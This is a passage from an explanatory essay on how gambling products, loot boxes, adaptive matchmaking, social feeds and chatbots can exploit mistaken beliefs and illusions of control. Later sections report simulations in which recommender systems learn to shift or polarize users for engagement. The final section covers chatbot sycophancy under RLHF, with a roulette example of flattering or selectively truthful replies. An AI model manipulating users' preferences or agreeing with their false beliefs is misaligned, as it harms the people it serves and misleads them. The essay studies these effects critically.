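The calculation is correct, but the assumption behind it is false, because the machine's odds never change. On Dixon's simulator, which also plays winning sounds for disguised losses, a player would hear those sounds on at least three out of four spins about 19% of the time. If only real wins made a sound, this would happen about 1% of the time.

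Peters argues that near misses, disguised losses, uncertain rewards and sound effects all strengthen this kind of learning through dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. The university's account describes this as an untested prediction. Researchers could test it, for example, by varying one feature at a time, but they would also have to ask players whether they thought the machine was hot, since people might play faster after a streak because they were enjoying themselves.

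*Gamble While You Gamble* describes Lucky Clover, an electronic game in Ontario that lists the player's last ten wins but none of the losses. The list is accurate, but someone looking for a pattern in it would be missing most of the results. The game also marks near misses in flashing red, and they occur on more than 30% of cards.

### Bets that look like skill

Some people are better than others at predicting sports results, so a bettor who feels skilful may be right. The more likely mistake is overestimating that skill.

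A *parlay* combines several bets into one that pays only if all of them win. Suppose each of four bets has an even chance of winning and would return $1.91 for every dollar staked. A single bet then loses 4.5% of the stake on average. The parlay returns $13.31 per dollar if it wins, but it wins only one time in 16, so the average loss is 17%.

Parlays also produce many near misses without any rigging. Someone who guesses will get exactly three of the four bets right 25% of the time and all four right 6.25% of the time, or four near misses for every win. With ten bets the ratio is ten to one, the same as for the jackpot symbol on Harrigan's clustered reel.

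Getting three of four picks right in a single parlay is very weak evidence of skill, though it may feel like proof. A bettor who could pick winners 55% of the time would get exactly three right in 30% of four-pick parlays, compared with 25% for someone who guesses and has a 50% chance on each pick.

Many online bookmakers also offer *cash-out*, which lets customers settle a bet early. If the first three parts of the parlay have won, the remaining bet is worth $6.65 on average, and the bookmaker might offer $6. Customers who accept have real control over how much risk they take, but they pay 65 cents for it. They might overrate their timing if they remember the times cashing out saved them from a loss and never check what would have happened otherwise.

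These arguments show how such bets could support an illusion of skill, but they don't establish that the bets do so. Experiments on these bets seem to be much rarer than experiments on slot machines. A good experiment would offer some people parlays and others single bets on the same matches, then ask both groups how well they expected to predict the next matches.

### DraftKings and its customers' losses

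In September 2026 *The New York Times* published an investigation of DraftKings, an American sports betting and online casino company. Tupikova's *NYT* (2026), a trade-press report on the findings, describes a 2023 model that ranked online casino players by how much they would lose per promotion. DraftKings then steered bonuses towards the highest-scoring players and shelved another model that dealt with harm. Former employees spoke on the record, according to Defector's *The Gambling Companies Need Their Customers' Misery* (2026).

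A customer soon filed a proposed class action in Boston, alleging that DraftKings used customers' data to find the gamblers most likely to lose and then sent them more promotions, as Tupikova reports in *Bettor Sues DraftKings, Alleging Its AI Model Steered Promotions to Likely Losers* (2026). ReadWrite's *DraftKings AI Gambling Promotions Lawsuit* (2026) adds that Massachusetts officials were considering oversight. The city of Baltimore had already sued DraftKings and its rival FanDuel in 2025, alleging that they targeted people with gambling problems. Both complaints contain allegations, not court findings.

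According to Tupikova's *DraftKings Tells Congress It Does Not Target Losing Bettors* (2026), three Democratic members of Congress asked DraftKings about its VIP programme and its use of AI. The company replied that it does not target bettors who are likely to lose, but it withheld figures on losses and revenue.

The dispute may partly be about words. In a casino game with a house edge of 5%, someone who bets $10,000 in total can expect to lose $500, and someone who bets $1,000 can expect to lose $50. Nobody can expect to win, so a list of the players likely to lose the most is much the same as a list of the players likely to bet the most. A company could call the players on that list its most valuable customers. In sports betting the two lists can differ, because some heavy bettors are skilled.

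In *I Deliberately Bet Like a Problem Gambler. DraftKings Made Me a VIP* (Pearson and Alcantara, 2026), journalist Jake Pearson describes losing $10,000 while testing DraftKings' safeguards by betting like a problem gambler. A week in, the company invited him to become a VIP. An email headed "Welcome to the DraftKings VIP Showcase" arrived the day after he lost $1,800 on basketball in one night. The company sent his first "responsible gaming" message after he had lost thousands of dollars, and it did so because the law required it, not because of how he had been betting. This is one person's experience, and it doesn't show whether the company invited him because of his losses, his large bets or something else, or whether a learned model was involved.

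### Finding believers and creating them

A model can find likely losers without creating a false belief in anyone. Suppose two casino customers each receive a $10 bonus, then bet $2,000 and lose $100. One knows the odds and enjoys the excitement, while the other thinks the machine is hot. A model that predicts loss per promotion would give both the same score.

The second customer's belief may still be the reason for the loss. If so, a model that learned to send bonuses to such people would have learned to exploit their false beliefs without changing them. Showing this would require evidence that the high scorers hold more false beliefs than other customers and lose more because of them.

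The evidence from slot machines suggests only a weak link between belief and problem gambling. In the study by Dixon and colleagues, beliefs about near misses and the stop button correlated with the severity of gambling problems at 0.19 to 0.24, so they account for about 4% to 6% of the differences in severity between people. A model that ranked customers by expected loss would probably rank some believers highly, along with many people who lose heavily for other reasons. The study didn't measure losses outside the laboratory, so the link between these beliefs and money lost could be stronger or weaker.

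The company could find out by explaining the odds clearly to a random half of its high scorers. If that half then lost less money than the other half, and the explanation had not put them off gambling in some other way, part of the profit from these customers would have depended on false beliefs.

Promotions might also create mistaken beliefs. A bonus pays for more rounds, which give the player more chances to see coincidences and streaks. An offer that arrives just after a loss might look like a sign that luck is about to turn. DraftKings could test this by sending bonuses at random and then asking all players, with or without a bonus, whether they thought they could influence or predict the results. Nothing reported about the company so far includes such a comparison.

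People invented the bonuses, and the reported model was used only to choose who should get them. Published descriptions are of a model that predicts losses, not a bandit or reinforcement learning system that tries out offers and keeps those that earn the most. Betting companies disclose little about their algorithms, so it is hard to say how many use systems that learn this way.

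## Loot boxes and games that adapt to the player

A video game publisher controls nearly everything players see of its lotteries, including the odds, the animation and the news of other people's prizes. It can also give each player different opponents, levels and offers.

### How a loot box works

When a player opens a loot box, the game draws a random number, looks up the matching item and reveals it with an animation. *Paying for loot boxes is linked to problem gambling* (Zendle, Cairns and Barnett, 2020) describes two well-known animations. In *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*, a reel of items spins, slows down and stops with the player's item in the centre, often right beside a rare one. In *Dota 2*, a spread of spinning items disappears bit by bit until only the player's item remains, and the last others to disappear are often extremely rare.

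The items shown on such a reel don't have to match the odds of winning them. If a rare item has a 1% chance of being won and the game fills the reel according to the true odds, a rare item will stop next to the winning position in about 2% of openings, or two near misses for every win. If a tenth of the items shown are rare, a rare item will stop there in 19% of openings. A designer or a learning algorithm could change that share without changing what players win.

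Published odds are often vague. *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets* (Dertwinkel-Kalt, Normann and colleagues, 2025) reports that the makers of *Apex Legends* state a 24.8% chance that a pack contains an "epic" item or better and a 7.4% chance that it contains a "legendary" one. If there were 50 equally likely legendary items, the chance of getting a particular one would be only about 0.15% per pack. News of other players' prizes can be selective. In *Clash Royale*, a message in the group chat announces the first time a member gets a valuable item, but common items are not announced.

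In *An Overview of Underlying Gambling-Related Psychological Features of Loot Boxes*, Zheng, Xiao and Sharman (2025) looked for such features in the first hour of play of 20 top-grossing mobile games. All 20 games converted money into an in-game currency, and 17 ranked items by rarity. Near misses often appeared alongside losses disguised as wins, such as duplicates of items the player already had. The study catalogued these features but did not test how they affect players.

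### When a win really is due

Many *gacha* games, named after Japanese capsule-toy machines, have a *pity counter*, which guarantees a rare item after a set number of failures. According to *Gacha Game* (2022), a paper on pricing, the system began with *Granblue Fantasy* in 2016, and before that the odds stayed the same from box to box. In the paper's example, a $2 box has a 1.6% chance of containing the desired item, so the item costs $125 on average.

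Suppose the company adds a counter that guarantees the item in the 90th box if the first 89 have failed:

| Failures so far | Chance in the next box, with the counter | Average number of boxes still needed, with the counter | Average number still needed, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 47.9 | 62.5 |
| 45 | 1.6% | 32.3 | 62.5 |
| 80 | 1.6% | 9.3 | 62.5 |
| 89 | 100% | 1 | 62.5 |

After 80 failures, a player in a game with the counter is right to think that the item will come soon, though without the counter the same belief would be the gambler's fallacy. Even with the counter, the belief is only partly true, because the next box is no more likely to contain the item than the first was.

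The counter reduces the average number of boxes players need, but the company can cancel this out by lowering the ordinary odds. At about 0.87% per box, players would again need 62.5 boxes on average. About 46% of those who kept opening boxes would reach the guarantee, compared with 24% at the original odds, so many more would see a long run of failures end in a certain win.

A player used to this counter might start a game that has the original odds but no counter, and still expect the item within 90 boxes. The player will get it by luck 77% of the time, and in the other 23% of cases will discover the mistake only after spending $180. Players who give up earlier never learn that there was no guarantee, and those who win earlier may take the win as confirmation that there was one.

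This is only arithmetic, and players may understand that different games have different rules. To find out, researchers could have some people play with a counter and others without one, then move everyone to a game that has none and ask after each failure how likely the next box is to win.

Pity counters may also appeal to people who have no such illusion. The buyers in *Gacha Game* give probabilities the wrong weight, which can lead them to abandon their original plan as failures add up, even if they don't believe that the odds have changed.

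### Lucky places and lucky times

Players have many theories about how to improve their draws. Qureshi's *Rituals of the Wish*, a 2026 proposal for a study of *Genshin Impact*, describes players who travel to a particular statue or shrine in the game before drawing. Uppercut's *Gatcha Game Superstitions* quotes a moderator of a *BTS World* forum who draws on the day new cards come out and says, "I've noticed I've gotten a few event cards that way." The moderator mentions only the release-day draws that produced event cards, and those alone can't show whether the timing helped.

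Sanmartín, Velasco and colleagues (2024), in *Do problematic gamblers and loot boxers share similar fallacies of thought?*, tried to measure such beliefs in 279 people in Spain. They adapted a gambling questionnaire to loot boxes, with statements such as "I have specific rituals and behaviours that increase my chances of winning." The average scores were:

| | People | Control over results | Ability to predict results |
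|---|---|---|---|
| Loot box buyers | 64 | 9.8 | 16.1 |
| Players who opened only free boxes | 104 | 8.8 | 16.1 |
| Gamblers treated for gambling problems | 41 | 9.3 | 17.2 |
| Other gamblers | 70 | 5.9 | 10.1 |

Buyers scored higher than the other gamblers on both control (an effect size r of 0.42) and prediction (0.43). But none of the other gamblers had ever played video games, and 93% of them were women, compared with 6% of the buyers. The groups could therefore differ for many reasons unrelated to loot boxes.

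The scores are also low. The control scale has four statements, each rated from 1 to 7, so the buyers' average total of 9.8 means they mostly disagreed. Buyers and people who opened only free boxes did not differ significantly on either scale, which gives little reason to think these beliefs lead people to pay. Some agreement may also be correct, since a player who tracks a pity counter can predict a win.

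Larger surveys have found similar results. *Exploring the relationships between psychological variables and loot box engagement, part 1* found that, among 1,495 buyers, those with more gambling-related beliefs tended to use loot boxes in riskier ways. *Monetization mechanisms in gacha games* (2025) reports that players' responses to pricing and pity counters depend on their belief in luck. Neither result shows whether the games created the beliefs.

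### Hidden odds and visible winners

Experiments can show whether a display creates a false belief. In *Deceptively Framed Lotteries*, 401 people acted as sellers of simple lotteries and another 401 as buyers. Each lottery paid a jackpot of 100 to 180 coins with a 1% chance, 10 coins with a larger chance, and otherwise nothing. Depending on their group, sellers could hide how the chance of winning was divided between the two prizes, show the five best results from 400 draws, or do both. Buyers knew how the five results had been selected.

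The buyers estimated how many jackpots they would win in 100 draws and stated the most they would pay for one draw. The correct estimate was always 1, and the average lottery was worth about 4.3 coins.

| Display | Estimated jackpots in 100 draws | Highest price, in coins |
|---|---|---|
| Full odds | 4.9 | 12.7 |
| Full odds and the five best draws | 9.4 | 16.3 |
| Hidden jackpot odds | 18.6 | 20.0 |
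| Hidden jackpot odds and the five best draws | 21.2 | 23.1 |

These buyers greatly overestimated how often a box contains a jackpot, which is a mistaken causal belief. It is not an illusion of control, because they didn't think their actions would change the odds.

The link from belief to spending is less certain. When Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues accounted for buyers' estimates, the displays no longer had a significant effect on price. But *What drives demand for loot boxes?* (Cordes, Dertwinkel-Kalt and Werner, 2024) reports an earlier, similar experiment with 617 people and no sellers. Hidden odds and selected winners together raised the price people would pay by 10 coins, roughly doubling it. The paper attributes this increase to inflated beliefs, but in its own regression a statistically significant 6 of the 10 coins remain after accounting for those beliefs.

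In a follow-up with 414 people, Cordes and colleagues kept both features but added unbiased information about the odds and said that the two prizes were not equally likely. This lowered people's estimates significantly, but the price they would pay hardly changed (p = 0.69). A correction can therefore improve beliefs without much effect on spending. Perhaps the thought of a jackpot attracts people even when they know it is unlikely.

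The sellers chose a misleading display 77% of the time when they could add the best draws, 79% when they could hide the odds, and 91% when they could do either or both. They received no feedback on sales, so they had to guess how buyers would react. A bandit algorithm could instead try each display and keep the one that earned the most revenue.

### Near misses, spending and gambling problems

Zendle and colleagues surveyed 1,200 people who had recently opened loot boxes. Those who spent more on them tended to have more severe gambling problems (a correlation of 0.30). The link was stronger among the 406 people who said their game showed near misses. But this difference explained only another 0.5% of the variation in severity, and the result was right at the paper's threshold for significance. The researchers relied on players to report whether their game showed near misses, and didn't ask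 what they thought near misses meant.

The main correlation, between loot box spending and problem gambling, also does not show that false beliefs cause the spending. People with gambling problems may buy loot boxes for the same reasons they gamble, and impulsive people may do more of both. Loot boxes may also lead some players into gambling.

Studies of how players respond to individual results are inconclusive. *The Candy Crush Sweet Tooth* found that near misses in the puzzle game Candy Crush increased frustration and the urge to continue, but it did not study loot boxes. *Rare Loot Box Rewards Trigger Larger Arousal and Reward Responses* found that rare items made people want to open more boxes, though they were watching videos rather than opening their own. Karhulahti (2024), in *Vitality structures in 'addictive' game design*, points out that near-miss effects have often failed to replicate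 even in gambling and are even harder to show in complex video games.

Publishers say that loot boxes add to the game. *A Welfare Analysis of Gambling in Video Games* (Amano and Simonov, 2023) examined this claim in a mobile puzzle game and estimated that the items' usefulness in play accounted for only 3% of the boxes' value to high spenders. That weakens the publishers' argument for this game, but it doesn't show that high spenders misjudge the odds, because they may enjoy opening the boxes.

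### Matchmaking that keeps people playing

Online games usually pair players of similar skill. Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017), in *EOMM*, propose choosing whichever pairs are most likely to keep playing. Several of them worked at the publisher Electronic Arts (EA), and they used 36.9 million one-on-one matches from one of its games. How many players stopped for at least a week depended on their last three results:

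| Last three results | Stopped playing for a week |
|---|---|
| Loss, loss, win | about 2.7% |
| Win, win, win | 3.7% |
| Win, win, loss | 4.9% |
| Loss, loss, loss | 5.1% |

Suppose a player who has just lost twice meets one who has just won twice. If the first player wins, the two players' risks of stopping add up to 7.6 percentage points (2.7 + 4.9). If the second player wins, they add up to 8.8 (5.1 + 3.7). A system that minimizes this total would therefore favor pairs in which the player on the losing streak is stronger.

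The full method predicts each player's risk of leaving from their last ten matches, how often they play and the likely result of the next match. It then pairs the waiting players to minimize the total risk. Chen and colleagues show that equal matches are best only under certain conditions, and that they are the worst choice if two draws would drive away more players than a win and a loss.

Under such a system, a player who had lost twice would win the next match more often than under ordinary matchmaking. The belief that a win is due after a run of losses would then be partly true, as it is with a pity counter. Players who didn't know about the system might credit the win to a new tactic, luck or improved skill. But the method might also work without any of these beliefs, if people simply like winning after a loss.

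Chen and colleagues tested the method only in simulations. It kept 0.3% to 1.1% more players playing after one round than skill-based matchmaking did when 200 to 500 were waiting, but slightly fewer when 100 were waiting. The simulated players stayed or left according to the same model that the method used to choose pairs, so the test couldn't show whether real people would respond as predicted. Chen and colleagues say the method could be used to maximize spending instead, but they don't report using it in a live game.

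### Difficulty, purchases and offers

EA has used a related method on real players. In another 2017 paper, Su Xue, who co-wrote *EOMM*, and other EA researchers described a system that adjusted the difficulty of levels to keep people playing for as long as possible. They reported using it in several EA games and raising engagement by up to 9%, without a noticeable effect on revenue. Someone who finally passes a level because it has become easier may think they have become better at the game. The reported gain doesn't show how many players believed this, or whether the belief kept them playing.

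A patent granted to the publisher Activision in 2017 covers matchmaking that encourages purchases. One version pairs a less experienced player with an expert who uses an item that the newcomer might want to buy. Another places someone who has just bought a weapon in a match where that weapon is especially effective, so that it seems like a good purchase. The buyer would then mistakenly credit the weapon alone with success that came partly from the choice of match. Activision said that a research team separate from its game studios had filed the patent and that no game had used it.

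Software can also learn which players to send offers to. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Runge and colleagues, who predicted which high-value players of a casual game were about to leave and used the predictions to make promotions more effective. A player who gets a discount just as they are losing interest may think the timing is luck. As with the DraftKings model, though, predicting who will leave is different from learning to mislead them.

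### Suspicions of secret odds

Some players believe that a game changes the odds based on what they do. Uppercut reports a belief that players should never draw at work, because the game "knows" and will punish them. Other players believe that work is a lucky place to draw.

Players can have plenty of reason to suspect the odds even when they are honest. If a million people each opened 200 boxes with a 1.6% chance and no pity counter, about 40,000 of them would never get the item. One player's records are rarely enough to show whether the odds are honest. A player would need to open about 1,600 boxes, at a cost of $3,200, to have a good chance of detecting that the odds had been halved.

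In 2024 South Korea's Fair Trade Commission fined the publisher Nexon for secretly reducing the odds of valuable results from paid items in *MapleStory*, in some cases to zero. These were changes to the general odds, not the work of a system that learned what to offer each player.

The evidence that companies adjust odds for individual players is much weaker. Cordes and colleagues mention allegations that publishers gave better odds to the video streamers they paid to open boxes. In 2020, players sued EA in California, alleging that it secretly adjusted the difficulty of its sports games to sell more packs of players. EA said it held a patent on such technology but had never used it in those games. The players dropped the case in 2021, after EA gave them technical information and access to its engineers.

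The outcome of that case is weak evidence about other publishers. If a company raised the odds for some players and lowered them for others, even the pooled records of thousands of customers could match the published odds.

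## Recommendation feeds

Social media users also can't see what causes the results they get, which are posts and videos rather than prizes. A *recommender system* predicts how a user would respond to each of many items, such as whether they would watch a video to the end, and ranks the items by those predictions. The system learns from what the user watches, skips and shares. This changes the next ranking, and so changes which items the user can respond to.

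Someone using a feed influences what it shows, unlike a slot machine player pressing the stop button, but can't easily tell which actions matter or how much. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, quote TikTok's advice that the best way to shape its feed is to "simply use and enjoy the app".

### Users' theories of the algorithm

Researchers call users' own explanations *folk theories*. Some are mistaken causal beliefs unrelated to control. In 2015 Eslami, Rickman and Vaccaro reported that Facebook users often blamed friends for excluding them when the ranking algorithm had left out the friends' stories. After learning about the algorithm, participants used Facebook more actively and felt more in control, so this false belief probably earned the company nothing.

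In a survey of 100 people for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), the vast majority thought that their behaviour affected their feeds, and 32 had deliberately interacted with posts, or avoided doing so, to influence what other people saw. Participants in *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026) believed that feeds exploited their interactions, which left them distrustful and frustrated. According to *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), people act on their theories about how feeds work to improve their feeds or make their own posts more visible. They also revise these theories with experience, but *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2024), a study of fan communities, notes that the theories are often not entirely accurate because users can't see how the system works.

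A user may come to believe that pulling down the screen to refresh a feed brings up better videos. Suppose one refresh in five puts a good video at the top. Someone who refreshes until a good one appears needs five tries on average, and always stops right after a success. If scrolling would have turned up a good video just as quickly, refreshing has no advantage, but a user who never tries scrolling instead won't find that out. Researchers seem not to have tested this belief directly. People may also refresh without believing this, since an unpredictable reward can sustain a habit by itself. If a system learned to save its best videos for just after a refresh, the belief would be true.

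Many TikTok creators add tags such as "#fyp" (for the "For You" page) because they believe the tags will influence recommendations, according to *Slapping Cats, Bopping Heads, and Oreo Shakes* (2021). *It took me almost 30 minutes to practice this* (2020), a study of dance videos, reports that some add "#xyzbca", a meaningless string that is supposed to trick the algorithm. Earlier research by Klug and colleagues, summarized in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (2022), found that users thought engagement, posting time and piling up hashtags helped videos reach more people, but the data supported only the first two.

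The evidence on tags is harder to interpret. *What we can learn from TikTok through its Research API* (2024) found that the roughly 15% of videos with a "viral" tag had significantly more views and likes than the rest. But creators who use such tags may also make better videos or have more followers. The study also suggests that TikTok may have reduced the weight of these tags. If it did, the belief that they increase views could have gone from true to false without creators noticing. Creators could test the belief by tossing a coin to decide which of their videos get the tag.

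### Whether feed controls work

The best-known test of feed controls is Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, by Ricks and McCrosky (2022). In it, 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. In the main experiment, pressing that button triggered one of YouTube's own buttons in the background, depending on the volunteer's randomly assigned group. The researchers then counted how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones.

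In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) used 139 accounts run by software. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as atheism or right-wing politics, and then used a single method up to 40 times to try to remove that topic from its recommendations. They also surveyed American YouTube users and asked those who had used a button to remove unwanted videos to rate how well it worked.

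| Button | Similar videos prevented, volunteers | Topic videos removed from homepage, test accounts | Users' rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% | 4.10 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% | 3.76 |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% | 2.52 |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% | 3.42 |

The two experiments' results differ most for "Not interested". The test accounts pressed it repeatedly on one topic and watched nothing in between, while the volunteers kept using YouTube as usual and may have watched videos similar to those they had rejected. The buttons' effects also depend on the page, as Liu and colleagues found no significant effect of any button on the suggestions beside a video. Users' ratings put the top two buttons in the same order as the volunteers' results, perhaps because the users' experience was more like the volunteers' than the test accounts'.

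Many users underestimate their control. Mozilla reports that people feel the buttons do not change their recommendations at all, and says they are right. In its own experiment, however, one button prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, about 44% of people had not known that "Not interested" existed.

Kaplan's team ran a more controlled test on TikTok. They had one account watch cooking videos, then sent TikTok's servers a copy of its viewing record on behalf of new accounts, so that several accounts started with the same history. Over the next 200 videos, two accounts kept watching cooking videos, two skipped them, and two watched them and then marked them "Not interested". Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for the accounts that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped and 4.75% for those that used the button. The 4.75% share was not significantly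 different from the share for accounts that had no history of watching cooking videos.

The button works, but a user could still give it too much credit. Someone who presses it and sees cooking fall from about 30% of the feed to 5% may attribute the whole drop of 26 percentage points to the button. That would be a mild mistaken causal belief, because skipping the videos would have achieved 14.5 points of the drop and the button added only about 11. In 15 further runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, the button reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did in ten runs, and the other five showed no significant difference.

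The effect also may not last. After 200 videos, some accounts stopped rejecting the topic and began watching it again. The feed then showed significantly more of the topic in 11 of 15 runs for accounts that had only skipped it, compared with 5 of 15 for those that had used the button. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse. It could harm someone trying to give up betting videos, but a person whose interest in cooking has returned would want the same response, and the two cases are hard to distinguish from viewing data.

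These results may date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier tests three years later and found that the situation had changed significantly. TikTok's own data on the test accounts suggested that the system may ignore explicit actions, such as likes, in some test conditions.

### Controls that do nothing

In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues tested whether a false sense of control affects users by giving them feed controls that didn't work. They found that people were more satisfied with a feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed did not do what they expected, users often blamed themselves.

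Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) tested this again in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*. They had 762 American adults browse a Twitter feed with no control, a working control or a fake one. The fake control was a slider that supposedly adjusted how popular the displayed posts were but actually put them in random order. It raised satisfaction only slightly, much less than in the earlier study, and a follow-up with 123 Twitter users found the same small effect.

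Satisfaction rose only among people who used the slider. Hsu and colleagues take this as evidence that expectations caused the effect, because neither having a slider on the screen nor seeing a random order without one made a difference. But people chose whether to use the slider, and those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways. The main outcomes were satisfaction and feelings of control, which don't show whether anyone would have kept using the feed longer.

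Users can also feel in control of something other than the ranking. Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026), in *Am I in Control?*, found that small changes to TikTok's design could strengthen users' sense of agency. Participants most liked a version divided into pages, although its measured effects were subtler. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding users' negative emotions and continuous usage intention in short video platforms*, use "illusion of control" to mean that people overestimate their ability to limit their own viewing, which they can do without any false belief about what a button does.

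### Simulated users whose preferences shift

Other researchers have simulated both the recommender and its users to see whether reinforcement learning would find ways to change people. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, represented each user's taste as a direction, *u*, and each item as another, *x*. Engagement is *u · x*, which is highest when the two point the same way. The chance that a user picks an item is proportional to

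share of that item in the selection × e^(β *u · x*)

The number β measures how consistently users pick what they like. If a selection is split evenly between items that score 1 and items that score 0, a user with β = 1 picks the better kind 73% of the time, and a user with β = 4 does so 98% of the time. In the simulation, β depended on taste and had two peaks, a low one of 1 at an angle of 80° and a high one of 4 at 270°. Users' tastes started around 130°. Users guessed from each selection what the feed would offer in future, and gradually adopted tastes that would be easier to satisfy.

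A system could therefore gain by moving users towards tastes that made them more predictable. Average results per user were:

| What the system maximized | Engagement | Engagement judged by users' original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement now | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-run engagement, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-run system got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its users ended up choosing items that would have been worthless to them by their original tastes. The penalty largely prevented this by also rewarding the system for items that suited users' original tastes, or the tastes they would have developed with a random feed. It reduced engagement by about 30%, which is more than the paper's phrase "slightly lower engagement" suggests.

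*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulates users who read political news. The system makes 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Of the five types of user, the "strong left" type initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. The crucial assumption is that an article from the opposing side makes partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can increase polarization, but say they greatly simplified it.

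The system used Q-learning, and its only inputs were how many articles it had recommended from each source and how many of them the user had clicked. It learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side the user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed articles from the other side, which got few clicks but hardened the user's views. In the second half it gained clicks by showing articles the user agreed with. It did not use this strategy on centrists, for whom it would not have worked.

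Whether showing right-wing articles to a "strong left" user increases total clicks depends on a number that the researchers chose. If the user's views never changed, thirty left-wing articles would bring 12 clicks. If the system instead used eight of those recommendations for right-wing articles, those would bring 0.8 clicks, and the other 22 would need to bring 11.2 to match that total. The eight articles would have to raise the user's click rate on left-wing articles from 40% to about 51%.

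A simple alternative policy, which recommended at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with the most successful source, got about as many clicks as the manipulative one. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training repeatedly led to the manipulative policy instead of this safer one. The result also means that a company could avoid the manipulation without losing many clicks, at least in this simulation.

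Both simulations show that a system can learn to change users without being programmed to, but neither includes an illusion of control. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions" and "beliefs" interchangeably, but a person's politics can harden without that person being wrong about cause and effect. The users in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues have a belief about what the feed will offer next, but not about what their own actions achieve. To study the illusion, researchers could simulate users who keep scrolling because they overestimate how much their likes improve the feed, and test whether the system learns to encourage that mistake.

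Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that they designed their setup to make manipulation advantageous, and that real users' preferences probably change in more complicated ways.

### Evidence from live feeds

No published study seems to show that a deployed feed has learned to sustain an illusion of control. Audits with test accounts can't show this because the accounts have no beliefs, but they can measure how strongly feeds respond to what an account watches. A Kaplan account searched for sports betting, watched 25 of the results, and then watched every betting video that appeared in its feed. Of the 200 videos that followed the search results, 89 were about betting, compared with 3 for an account that skipped everything. The audit didn't examine whether those videos mostly celebrated winning bets, but if they did, they could strengthen a viewer's belief in a betting system.

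*Shape Your Feed* (2026) reports an experiment that ran for several months on a live feed in the United States and Canada. The researchers replaced standard feedback options, such as "spam", with buttons worded to suit each post. When the system also used the feedback to rerank the feed, users dismissed and disliked fewer posts. Without the reranking, the new buttons drew 3.3% more clicks but did not significantly improve the feed.

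The experiment didn't measure whether people who pressed those buttons thought this improved their feeds. But it shows how a company could end up encouraging that belief. A system rewarded for clicks on feedback buttons would keep the new buttons even if they improved nothing, while a system rewarded for reducing dislikes would get no reward for keeping them without the reranking.

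## Chatbots, users' approval and persuasion

A feed can only choose among existing posts, but a chatbot writes its own replies, so it can respond to an individual user's theory about what causes what. If training strengthens the replies that users approve of, the chatbot can learn to agree with theories that are wrong. Researchers call this tendency to tell users what they want to hear *sycophancy*.

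### A betting system and the replies to it

Suppose a user bets $10 on red at a roulette table with a single zero, doubles the bet after each loss, and stops at the first win or after six losses. Each cycle ends with either a $10 profit or a $630 loss. The user tells a chatbot that twenty cycles out of twenty ended in a profit, and concludes that doubling after a loss beats the casino.

The record is real, but 69% of players would have the same one after twenty cycles, because the chance of losing six times in a row in a cycle is only (19/37)⁶, or 1.8%. On average, a cycle still loses about $1.74. The user mistakenly believes that doubling causes a profit, but it only turns many small losses into a few big ones.

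The chatbot could praise the system and suggest a larger first bet. It could also say, truthfully, that such a system wins 98% of its cycles, without mentioning the $630 loss in a losing cycle. It would help the user more by explaining the arithmetic or offering to simulate ten thousand cycles. But the user rates the reply tonight, while $200 ahead, and has not yet had a losing cycle. A thumbs-up doesn't show whether the user liked the help or the agreement.

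There is some evidence that people tend to reward agreement. Many companies train chatbots by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which works much like the training of Meta's ad model but bases scores on people's comparisons of replies instead of on clicks. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues analysed comparisons collected by the AI company Anthropic and found that raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs.

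The Korean blogger Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot agreed with them enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again, while those whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more. An ordinary, widely used chatbot had much the same effect as the agreeable one.

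A modest preference can have a large effect in training. Companies usually penalize a model for drifting from its earlier self, as Meta did with its ad text. If β is the weight of that penalty, the policy that maximizes the score minus the penalty gives each reply a

new probability proportional to old probability × e^(score ÷ β)

Suppose the chatbot originally agrees with the roulette player 20% of the time and corrects the mistake otherwise. If we give agreement an invented score of 0.8 and correction 0.6, the chatbot ends up agreeing 65% of the time with β = 0.1 and 93% of the time with β = 0.05. If users liked both replies equally, it would still agree 20% of the time.

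*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves more generally that training increases sycophancy when agreeable replies are overrepresented among the earlier model's highest-scoring replies. The paper also derives a remedy. Of the policies that agree no more than the earlier model did, it selects the one closest to the usual result of training. In the roulette example, this would hold agreement at 20% but not reduce it.

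Rewarding a chatbot for continued use can also train it to agree with users' mistaken beliefs. A gambler who believes in a betting system may return before every casino visit to discuss the next bet, while one who understands the odds has little more to ask.

### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

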